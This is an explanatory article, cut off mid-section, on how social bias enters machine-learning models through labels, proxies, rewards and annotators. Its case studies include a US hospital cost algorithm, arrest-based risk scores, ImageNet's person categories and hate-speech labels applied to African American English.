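# How social bias enters supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning

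## What do social bias and the three kinds of machine learning mean?

In machine learning, a program works out a rule, called a model, from data instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or portrays social groups that is wrong by some stated standard. A social group is a set of people who share an attribute such as race, gender, age, disability, language or dialect. The difference can be an error about a person, as when a passport system in New Zealand rejected an Asian man because it registered his eyes as closed. It can also be an association that the data contained, as in a family of language tools, built from news articles, in which the word "nurse" sits closer to "female" than to "male". *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) mentions both examples.

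How such differences get into a model depends on how the model learns.

### Supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, a program learns to map inputs to outputs from examples that carry the desired output. That output is the label. A spam filter is the everyday case: people mark thousands of messages as spam or not spam, and the program searches for a rule whose verdicts agree with the marks. Hellström and colleagues give the usual formal version. Each example *i* has a list of features *xᵢ* (for instance, the words in a message) and a label *yᵢ*. Training looks through a chosen family of functions for the function *f* with the smallest total error, often

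L(f) = Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

This formula doesn't measure whether the labels are right. If the people marking the mail routinely labeled legitimate messages in broken English as spam, a filter that matched their labels would get a perfect score. Besides supplying the labels, people decide which features to record and what the label is supposed to represent.

Unsupervised learning finds structure in data without using labels. For example, a photo application can sort a family's pictures into piles, one per face, without being given any names. People supply the corpus, the collection of text or images from which the program learns. The term also covers a method that is very important for language models, in which part of the data is hidden and the program predicts it. Given the opening of a sentence, the program predicts the next word, and its prediction is checked against the word that actually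 follows. Many researchers call this "self-supervised" learning, since there is a right answer but no person had to write it down as a label.

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. A robot vacuum cleaner might gain points for collecting dust and lose points for hitting the furniture. The rule it uses to choose its next action is its policy. The aim is usually a high total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. This total can be written as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The program also has to try actions that have not yet been shown to be good. One common method takes the action it currently estimates to be best with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε.

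In reinforcement learning, people supply a reward and an environment, which is whatever the learner acts on, real or simulated. In *Learning in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Jiménez Schlegl (2021) points out that the designer decides which observations count toward the reward and how much weight each one gets. A robot vacuum cleaner that loses no points for noise will run at full power beside a sleeping child. Jiménez Schlegl classes most reinforcement learning as unsupervised because no teacher shows the robot the correct action. It is more commonly treated as a separate kind of learning, because the reward measures how well the learner did but doesn't identify what it should have done.

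### How a language model passes through all three

A modern language model goes through each of these kinds of learning in turn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into data collection, pretraining and post-training, followed by the steps that turn a model into a product. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model predicts text from a huge corpus, which is broken into tokens (words or pieces of words). The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions.

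The proportions are known for a few models whose makers publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and then a stage on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. Training the larger model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, with about 47 days spent on these three stages and about nine on all of post-training.

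Developers usually begin post-training by training the model to reproduce good answers to prompts. This is supervised learning in which each label is a whole answer. People used to write most of these examples, but other models now write many of them.

Preference training usually comes next. Annotators, who may be people or models, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to those choices so that it can score any answer, then use the scores as the reward. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as fine-tuning directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Its training procedure is closer to supervised learning, though the labels record which answer an annotator preferred, not which answer is correct.

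The last stage in many training recipes is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A fixed rule replaces the reward model and checks, for example, whether a program passed its tests or a number matches the known solution. The rule does not score tone or politeness, so it suits mathematics and code.

Developers vary the order of these stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists them for several open models: OLMo 2 was trained by imitation, then on preference pairs, then with verifiable rewards, while Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before preference pairs, and one version of OLMo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The stages can also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. If a finished chatbot stereotypes a group, the cause could therefore lie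 in the corpus, the example answers, the preferences or the rewards, and the chatbot's output alone will rarely be enough to tell which.

### Inductive, statistical and social bias

The word "bias" has older technical meanings unrelated to prejudice, and switching between those and the social meaning causes much confusion.

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lets a learner go beyond its examples. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of data perfectly, but most of them are useless on a new case because they only memorise the old ones. Every learner therefore has to prefer some functions to others, for instance straight lines to wild curves, so having an inductive bias is not a fault. A model with too few assumptions fits the noise in its data, while one with too many misses the pattern. Hellström and colleagues trace this use of the word "bias" to Tom Mitchell's 1980 paper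 "The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations".

Statistical bias is systematic error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), from the US standards institute NIST, contrasts it with random error, which may distort a single result but balances out on average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has a statistical bias. It arises in data about people when the sample does not resemble the population or the measurements are consistently wrong. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from lending. Records of past repayment often count only loans from formal banks, and immigrant communities have historically lent to one another informally, so the records understate how reliably their members repay.

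Social bias can come from a skewed sample or from an assumption that suits the majority, since either may make a model work worse for one group. But a statistical bias can be socially harmless, and a model without statistical bias can still treat people in a way that many would call unjust.

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) distinguish two kinds of harm, following earlier work by Barocas and colleagues. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or a resource, such as a job or a loan. A representational harm occurs when a system stigmatises or stereotypes a group, even if nobody suffers a measurable loss. Allocative harms get more attention, partly because they are easier to measure.

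### Error-rate gaps and calibration

Work on allocation very often uses two measures. Suppose a bank's model puts each applicant's risk of default at either 60% or 20%, and the bank refuses everyone at 60%. The figures below are invented, with 100 applicants in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 60% | 50 people, 30 would default | 20 people, 12 would default |
| Score of 20% | 50 people, 10 would default | 80 people, 16 would default |
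| Default rate at the 60% score | 60% | 60% |
| Default rate at the 20% score | 20% | 20% |
| Would repay, but refused (false positives) | 20 of 60, or 33% | 8 of 72, or 11% |
| Would default, but approved (false negatives) | 10 of 40, or 25% | 16 of 28, or 57% |

The scores in this table are calibrated within groups, which means that in each group, the share of people with a given score who default equals that score. A loan officer can therefore read a score of 60% as a 60% chance of default, whichever group the person belongs to. In the notation of Mitchell and colleagues, P[Y = 1 | S, A = a] = S, where Y = 1 means default, S is the score and A is the group.

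An error-rate gap is the difference between two groups in how often a model errs. Here the gap in false positives is 22 percentage points, and a reliable applicant from group A is three times as likely to be refused as one from group B. The gap in false negatives runs the other way, so the choice of error to count matters. The bank lends to more than half of group B's future defaulters but only a quarter of group A's. Overall accuracy is 70% for group A and 76% for group B, which hides most of the difference in each type of error.

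So the same model passes one reasonable test and fails another. This conflict extends beyond the invented example, because calibration and equal error rates generally cannot both hold when groups differ in their underlying rates and prediction is imperfect.

### Why a charge of bias needs a standard

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard and conclude that the same thing may be biased by one standard and not by another. In their example from the American labour market, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both shares deviate from the share of women in the general population. Deciding whether either deviation is morally wrong requires further facts and a moral standard to judge them by.

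Schwartz and colleagues describe two legal standards that US courts use. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a policy neutral on its face disproportionately harms a group. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies generally take it as evidence of adverse impact when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If an employer hires half of the men who apply and 39% of the women, the ratio is 0.78, so the rule applies whether or not the employer meant to discriminate.

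The hardest disagreement is about models that correctly describe an unequal society. On one side, *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) argues that a prediction is fair if it captures how the world actually is for each individual, and that injustice should be corrected in the rule that turns predictions into decisions. For example, where employers discriminate against women, an accurate model will predict that women have lower chances of re-employment, and a job centre can use that prediction to offer them more help. A model adjusted to show equal chances would hide the injustice that the centre wants to correct.

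The other side answers that accurate data about an unjust world perpetuates the injustice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even if crime could be measured perfectly, leaving the data free of statistical bias, crime rates would still reflect social conditions, including the choice of what counts as a crime. Danks and London add that some models change what they predict. An algorithm that allocates health care, for example, affects the population's future health, so its makers might deliberately train it on data showing the distribution they want, accepting a statistical bias to meet a moral standard.

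Part of the disagreement is about facts that nobody can observe directly. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) distinguishes the quality of interest from the data meant to record it, and calls the assumption that the two are essentially the same "what you see is what you get". The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that groups do not differ in the underlying quality. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) illustrates the choice with arrests. If police arrest one group far more often for the same offence, the recorded rates of reoffending will differ even where the true rates do not, and a model trained on the records will probably discriminate. Since the true rates typically can't be observed, either assumption has to come from outside the data.

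The mirror view is strongest when a separate decision follows the prediction and the person making that decision means well, a condition its defenders state themselves. The view is weaker when no separate decision follows. For example, when a language model writes a story about a nurse, the reader sees the output directly, with no allocation rule to correct it first. The difficulty with the view that models should meet an ideal is that somebody must choose the ideal and decide how far to depart from the facts to reach it.

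### Where harm can enter

"The data are biased" is a common diagnosis, but it is often useless because it doesn't identify what to change. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She suspects a shortage of examples, adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker has a model that rates job applicants from their résumés and gives women lower ratings. He also collects many more examples of women, but his model doesn't improve, because the labels are ratings by people who judged women more harshly, and the new examples contain the same prejudice.

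Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm, each tied to a stage in a model's life cycle. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Source | Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world before any data collection | Accurate data record an unjust state of affairs | Word associations that tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men |
| Representation bias | Choosing and sampling a population | A group contributes too few examples | Pregnant people, perhaps 5% of a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 40 |
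| Measurement bias | Choosing features and labels | A recorded quantity is a poor or uneven stand-in for the real one | More recorded mistakes at a factory that managers watch more closely |
| Aggregation bias | Defining the model | One rule covers groups for whom the same data mean different things | General language tools that mistake a local rapper's lyrics for threats in young Chicagoans' tweets |
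| Learning bias | Optimising the model | The training objective widens a gap between groups | Shrinking a model, which costs most on attributes that are rare in the data |
| Evaluation bias | Testing | The test data do not resemble the people who will use the system | Two common face benchmarks in which dark-skinned women were 7.4% and 4.4% of the images |
| Deployment bias | Use | People use the system for something other than its purpose | Scores for the risk of reoffending that help to set the length of a sentence |

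The scheme is useful in practice because it helps match remedies to causes. Gathering more data changes the sampling but not the measurement, which is why it worked for the heart-attack model and failed for the hiring model. Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that the categories overlap, and a single system can fall into several at once. Their scheme also mainly covers supervised prediction. It has no row for a reward or for a preference between two answers, although a reward is much like a measured label, since both use a number that can be recorded in place of the outcome somebody wants.

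### The claim that learning algorithms are neutral

Two of Suresh and Guttag's seven sources, aggregation and learning bias, lie in the model and its training method rather than in the data. Many engineers disagree and attribute bias to the data. Jiménez Schlegl writes that learning algorithms are "in principle neutral" and that bias comes from the data they learn from, with the definition of the reward in reinforcement learning as an exception. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made a similar argument in 2020, after a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into a white man. He blamed a training set consisting mainly of white faces and said that the exact same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

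This is partly right, since the same procedure does yield very different models from different data. In the philosophical paper *Fuck the Algorithm*, named after a chant of British students protesting against computed exam grades, Stinson (2025) grants that pieces of mathematics cannot be prejudiced, but objects that an algorithm in the ordinary sense is a set of rules for a particular task. Stinson's example is alphabetical order, which is a fair way to split a queue at a conference desk. But when Toronto-area school boards used it to fill online classes in 2020 and could not hire teachers fast enough, children whose surnames began with Z waited an extra two weeks for lessons, and the overwhelming majority of them were Chinese-Canadian. These children waited longer because of the sorting rule, not because of any error in the data.

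The example shows that a neutral-looking rule can discriminate in use. But it involves no learning, so it doesn't show whether a learning algorithm adds bias beyond what its data contain. Testing that requires keeping the data fixed, changing only the training method, and checking whether the gap between groups changes, as researchers have done with groups that are scarce in the data. If the gap changes, the data cannot fully explain it.

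## How does the choice of what to predict bias a supervised model?

A supervised model needs a label for every training example, but the outcome people care about is often missing from the records. A hospital that wants to know who is sickest has bills and diagnosis codes, and a court that wants to know who will commit another crime has a list of arrests. Developers therefore train on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one they want. If the proxy understates the real outcome more for one group than another, even a model that predicts the proxy perfectly will treat the groups unequally.

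Suppose a clinic offers extra nursing to every patient whose predicted cost for next year is at least $8,000, and its model predicts every bill to the dollar. In group A, each point on a scale of medical need leads to $1,000 of care. Patients in group B have poorer access to doctors, so each point leads to only $700 of care.

| Need | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $8,000, admitted | $5,600, refused |
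| 10 | $10,000, admitted | $7,000, refused |
| 12 | $12,000, admitted | $8,400, admitted |

A patient in group A qualifies with a need of 8, while a patient in group B must have a need of 8 ÷ 0.7, or about 11.4. If equal need costs a fraction d less in group B, a threshold of n for group A becomes n ÷ (1 − d) for group B. As with Suresh and Guttag's hiring model, more training data would not help. The unequal treatment arises because equal need costs less in group B than in group A. If care cost 30% less for everyone, the clinic could lower its cut-off to $5,600 and admit everyone with a need of 8 or more.

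### Health care costs as a label for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows this pattern in a commercial product that US health systems used to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

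These researchers had a commercial algorithm's inputs, label and scores, which outsiders can rarely see, as well as data on the patients' later health. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

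Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, so the finding does not rest only on counts of diagnoses. Yet the algorithm predicted cost about as accurately for Black patients as for White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The algorithm would therefore have looked well calibrated when checked against cost, the label it was trained to predict.

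The two findings are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Their average spending was still higher ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker overall. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport and competing demands from work or childcare, and to lower trust in doctors and discrimination by them.

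The researchers simulated a swap to estimate how many people the bias affected. They replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swap used illnesses recorded after the algorithm had made its predictions, which no real model could use, so this widely quoted figure does not measure the effect of changing the label, though it is sometimes taken to.

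In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the effect of the label by training three new models in the same way but on different labels. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest in data held back from training.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
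| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group then accounted for less of the total spending, which is a drawback if the aim is to find expensive patients. Predicting cost was defensible because the programmes are partly meant to save money, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and do not reduce costs across the board.

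### What happened to the cost algorithms

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the improved version was still planned for a future round of development.

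The company was more defensive in public. Government Technology reported that New York's health and financial regulators had told UnitedHealth Group to show that its product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost", which was true but did not address whether it discriminated. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, its subsidiary Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", saying that cost was only one of many elements in the decision and that the doctor's expertise mattered most.

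At this hospital, at least, enrolment records show that doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%.

Models that identify high-risk patients remain common. In a national survey by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues, about two-thirds of US hospitals used AI or predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025). The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) adds that 79% used them to identify high-risk outpatients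 for follow-up care, and that hospitals were less likely to evaluate such models than those for clinical care. These figures do not include how many of the models still predict cost.

Parts of public insurance also still use spending as the prediction target. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes formulas that predict patients' spending to set payments to health plans, and tests versions meant to set fairer spending targets for minority groups. Runquist (2026) warns in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect unequal treatment, while the federal government is narrowing its requirements.

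### Arrests as a label for crime

Obermeyer and colleagues could check medical costs against blood tests, but courts have no similar way to check arrest records against the crimes people commit. Developers use those records to build and test the tools that many US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and the records capture some groups' offences more fully than others'.

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to measure the effect. Their starting point is a simple division:

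crimes = arrests ÷ arrest rate

If police hypothetically made an arrest for 5% of one group's drug offences and 2% of another's, ten arrests in each group would imply 200 offences in the first and 500 in the second. The researchers estimated the real share of offences that lead to arrest from two national surveys. In one, people describe their own drug use and drunk driving, and in the other, victims describe thefts and assaults. The researchers then distributed the estimated unrecorded offences among 10,000 people with criminal records in Harris County, Texas, and calculated four risk scores for each person, none of which uses race as an input.

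Among people of the same age and sex with similar arrest records, Black people scored higher than White people by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of each tool's range. Among people with similar estimated offending, the gap was 4.5 to 11 percent. Matching on arrests hid most of this gap because Black and White people with the same number of arrests had probably not committed the same number of offences.

The larger figures depend on assumptions, because Zilka and colleagues applied national arrest rates to one county and could not know which individuals had committed the unrecorded crimes. The gap between Black and White people persisted when they varied these assumptions, but their estimates for Hispanic people were unstable. The study is therefore stronger evidence that arrest data can conceal a bias than of how large that bias is. When police also use past arrests to decide where to patrol, the error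 can reinforce itself.

### When more information makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that when the label is biased, giving a model more features can make its predictions of the true outcome worse. Developers often include every feature they have because they assume the model will ignore the useless ones.

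Two people each have three past arrests, and one of them lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave, that person has probably committed fewer crimes and is less likely to commit another, because it takes fewer offences to be arrested three times where there are more police. But that person is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained to predict arrests, with neighbourhood as an input, will therefore give a higher score to the person who poses the lower risk.

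The general rule compares people who are alike on the model's other features. If, among them, a feature's correlation with the proxy and its correlation with the true outcome have opposite signs, the developer should leave it out. In the example, heavy policing goes with more future arrests and less future crime. The rule holds exactly when the feature enters the model's prediction linearly, and it follows from a broader result about the mean squared error against the true outcome:

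(error with the feature) − (error without it) = V − 2C

Here V is the amount by which the fuller model's predictions vary among people who are alike on the other features. C is the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome among the same people, averaged over the population. V can't be negative, so if C is zero or negative, any feature that changes the predictions makes them worse. The feature also makes them worse if C is positive but less than half of V, so adding a feature can do harm even when it moves the predictions weakly in the right direction. When the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, unrelated to any feature, the usual advice holds and more information helps.

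Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic illnesses, and more Black patients.

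However, dropping information is not always right. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a risk model in which family history of disease was a less reliable input for Black participants. The version without race underestimated their risk. Adding race raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. Race helped here because the fault was in an input, and the model could use race to correct for it. The correlation with the true outcome is usually unobservable, so a developer needs to know something about how the records were produced to apply the opposite-signs rule.

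### Why testing on the same label misses the fault

Developers normally test a model on examples they held back from training. This shows whether the model has only memorised its data, but the held-back labels come from the same source and contain the same bias. In the policing example, the model with the neighbourhood feature would predict the held-back arrests better, so a developer who trusted the test would choose it.

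Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, showed this by adding a known bias to real data. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of b points, and trained models on the altered scores. A language model converted the applicants' résumés, essays, letters and transcripts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. The trained models received these embeddings as input, but did not receive gender as an input.

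The embeddings still contained information about gender. Given the embeddings of one random man and one random woman, a model could tell which was the man's 99.6% of the time, and 81.3% of the time after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues. At b = 2.5, almost no women remained in the top fifth of applicants. The average true score of that group also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

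The researchers also trained models on 396 criteria that they had drawn up with the admissions staff, such as past coursework and work experience. These models predicted the altered scores less accurately than the embedding models did, but the true scores more accurately, so a developer with only the altered scores would have picked the worse model. The experiment somewhat favours the criteria, because the admissions office that helped write them also gave the "true" scores. When Isley and colleagues simulated a bias towards economics, business and engineering graduates, the quality of the admitted class fell even when the models used the criteria, because they included a student's subject.

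*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a different test, which does not require the true outcome. It checks whether an algorithm predicts acceptable outcomes, such as later grades or employment, better than it predicts something it should not, such as race. In an admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race, though failing the test is inconclusive. The test would detect a model that had mostly learned to recognise a group. It could easily miss a case like Impact Pro, which was biased because it predicted cost, an outcome that looks acceptable.

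### Outcomes that are visible only for some people

Sometimes the label is accurate but exists only for people whom an earlier decision favoured. A bank must make a loan to learn whether the applicant repays it. An employer sees only the work of people it hired, and a court sees reoffending only among people who were free to reoffend. Researchers call these selective labels.

Past lending decisions can distort a model in either direction. Suppose loan officers approve low-income applicants from group B only if they make an excellent impression in person, which nobody records. If 10% of those borrowers default but 30% of all low-income applicants in group B would, a model trained on the borrowers will underestimate the risk that the rest would default. If officers instead required a record of high income from group B, the model would have no examples of the group's poorer applicants, and its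 predictions for them would have to be based on other people.

The missing labels also hide mistaken refusals. A bank records a loss when a borrower defaults, but it doesn't find out when an applicant it refused would have repaid. A bank that has wrongly refused group B for years can therefore test a new model on all its past loans and find no sign of the error. It could learn more by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but this costs money, and a court can hardly release dangerous defendants at random to get better data.

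### Patients' pain in place of doctors' grades

A better label can sometimes come from the people the model is about. In 2021 a team that included Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan, who also worked together on the cost study, examined why Black patients with knee arthritis report much more pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress. Or the grading system, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, might overlook physical causes.

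A model trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would have missed whatever they missed. The team trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray, using 25,049 images from 2,877 people, and tested it on 1,295 others. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. The radiologists' grades explained 9% of that gap, and the network's predictions explained 43%. The network still predicted pain after the researchers controlled for race, so it had not simply learned to recognise Black patients.

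Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to have a visible cause in the knee. This could affect treatment because severity on an X-ray influences who gets a new joint. If surgeons used the network's measure instead of the standard grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. However, the network's measure explained only 16% of the variation in pain between individuals, compared with 10% for the standard grade, and the team could not identify which image features the network relied on. The study also did not test whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

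### The objection that every label is a proxy

Reported pain is a proxy too, since people describe the same sensation differently. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients more often go undiagnosed, the improved hospital algorithm would still underestimate their needs. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a paper on biased data and the EU's AI Act, calls measurement bias inevitable, which would mean that changing the label only replaces one bias with another.

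Every label is an imperfect proxy, but some fail more unevenly across groups than others, and the hospital experiment found large differences between three plausible ones. Comparing proxies with different weaknesses can also help check a result. For example, diagnosis counts showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, and so did blood pressure readings, which don't depend on whether a doctor has made a diagnosis. Such comparisons need not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method that identified the least biased of the same three hospital labels from the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

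The objection is stronger where no better label exists. Surveys can estimate how much crime a group commits, but they can't supply a particular defendant's true record. In other cases a better label exists but takes work to collect. Coston describes a British welfare agency that wanted to detect fraud but trained its algorithm to predict whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which mixed deliberate fraud with honest mistakes. Investigators later found that the algorithm made more errors for some age and disability groups. Establishing intent in every case would be slow. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample in such situations. Even if the sample is too small to train a model, researchers can use it to decide which features to leave out.

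## How do annotators' judgements become a model's judgements?

Many labels come from people whom a developer pays to judge, for example, whether a comment is abusive, rather than from existing data such as hospital bills and arrest records. The developer writes guidelines and a list of categories, selects the items and recruits annotators. Several annotators judge each item, and the developer combines their answers into one label, usually by majority vote. A classifier then learns to reproduce these labels. Differences between groups can enter at each of these steps. Most of the evidence concerns hate speech and other abusive language, which platforms use classifiers to detect and people often disagree about.

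### Guidelines and lists of categories

Researchers have no common definition of hate speech. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 datasets in 36 languages and found that 23 had no definition, 71 used an existing one and 41 used a new one. Two classifiers described as hate speech detectors may therefore have learned to detect different things.

The choice of items to annotate matters too. Abusive posts are rare, so 73 of the datasets used keyword searches to find them. A search for a slur also finds posts by members of the insulted group who use the word among themselves, and it misses hostility that contains no slur, such as many antisemitic conspiracy theories.

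Sometimes the categories are prejudiced before any annotator sees them. The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs behind much of the progress in image recognition. Its makers took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton University began in the 1980s, searched the web for pictures of each, and paid online workers to check the results. Each worker saw one category, its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on every picture that showed that category (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019, *Towards Fairer Datasets*).

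This works for "Burmese cat", but the list also had about 2,800 categories of people, which Crawford and Paglen examined in the essay *Excavating AI*. A photograph of a child in sunglasses carried the label "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". Other categories were racist or misogynistic slurs. Workers could object to a category only by selecting no images for it. To show what a model would learn from such labels, Crawford and Paglen trained one on the "person" categories alone and let the public upload photographs of themselves for it to classify.

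Yang and colleagues, who include creators of ImageNet, largely confirmed the problem. They asked 12 graduate students to flag categories that were offensive or could offend when applied to a stranger's photograph. The students flagged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories, and those they flagged contained 600,040 images. The researchers judged only 158 of the remaining 1,239 categories to describe something visible. "Philanthropist", for example, is harmless, but nobody can see philanthropy in a photograph, so annotators had to rely on their assumptions about what a philanthropist looks like.

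The effect on other systems was probably limited, because most research used a subset of 1,000 categories. Only three of those described people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The Art Newspaper (2019) reported in September that the ImageNet team would remove about half of the images of people. Crawford and Paglen welcomed this as a first step, but doubted that cleaning the data would solve the deeper problem of classifying people by their looks.

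Their essay also drew a detailed attack from Michael Lyons, a co-creator of JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women's facial expressions that the essay uses as its first example. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), Lyons objects that the essay lumps very different collections together. JAFFE's makers photographed volunteers in a laboratory to study how people perceive expressions, and others only later used the pictures to train classifiers. Lyons also accuses Crawford and Paglen of a double standard, since they criticised the use of people's photographs without consent but exhibited the volunteers' faces in art shows without asking them. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), he complains that a journal had since republished the essay almost unchanged. These are serious objections to the essay as a general account of training data, but they don't challenge its evidence about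 ImageNet's labels, which Lyons does not defend.

### Hate-speech labels and African American English

Even with reasonable categories, annotators can misread people who speak differently from them. They usually see only the text of a post, not who wrote it. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave the first a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

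In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) provided early evidence that such errors begin with the labels. They took two widely used sets of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely annotators were to mark it "offensive" in the first set (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35). The researchers then trained a classifier on each set and tested it on tweets held back from training.

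| | African American English | English typical of White users |
|---|---|---|
| First set: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| First set: wrongly classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second set: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Second set: wrongly classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

In the first set, the classifier was more accurate on African American English, yet it flagged almost half of the tweets in that dialect that annotators had not marked as offensive. This was possible because annotators had marked most tweets in this set as offensive, and the classifier labelled those correctly. The false alarms are errors when judged by the annotators' own labels, so the classifier added mistakes to any that the annotators made.

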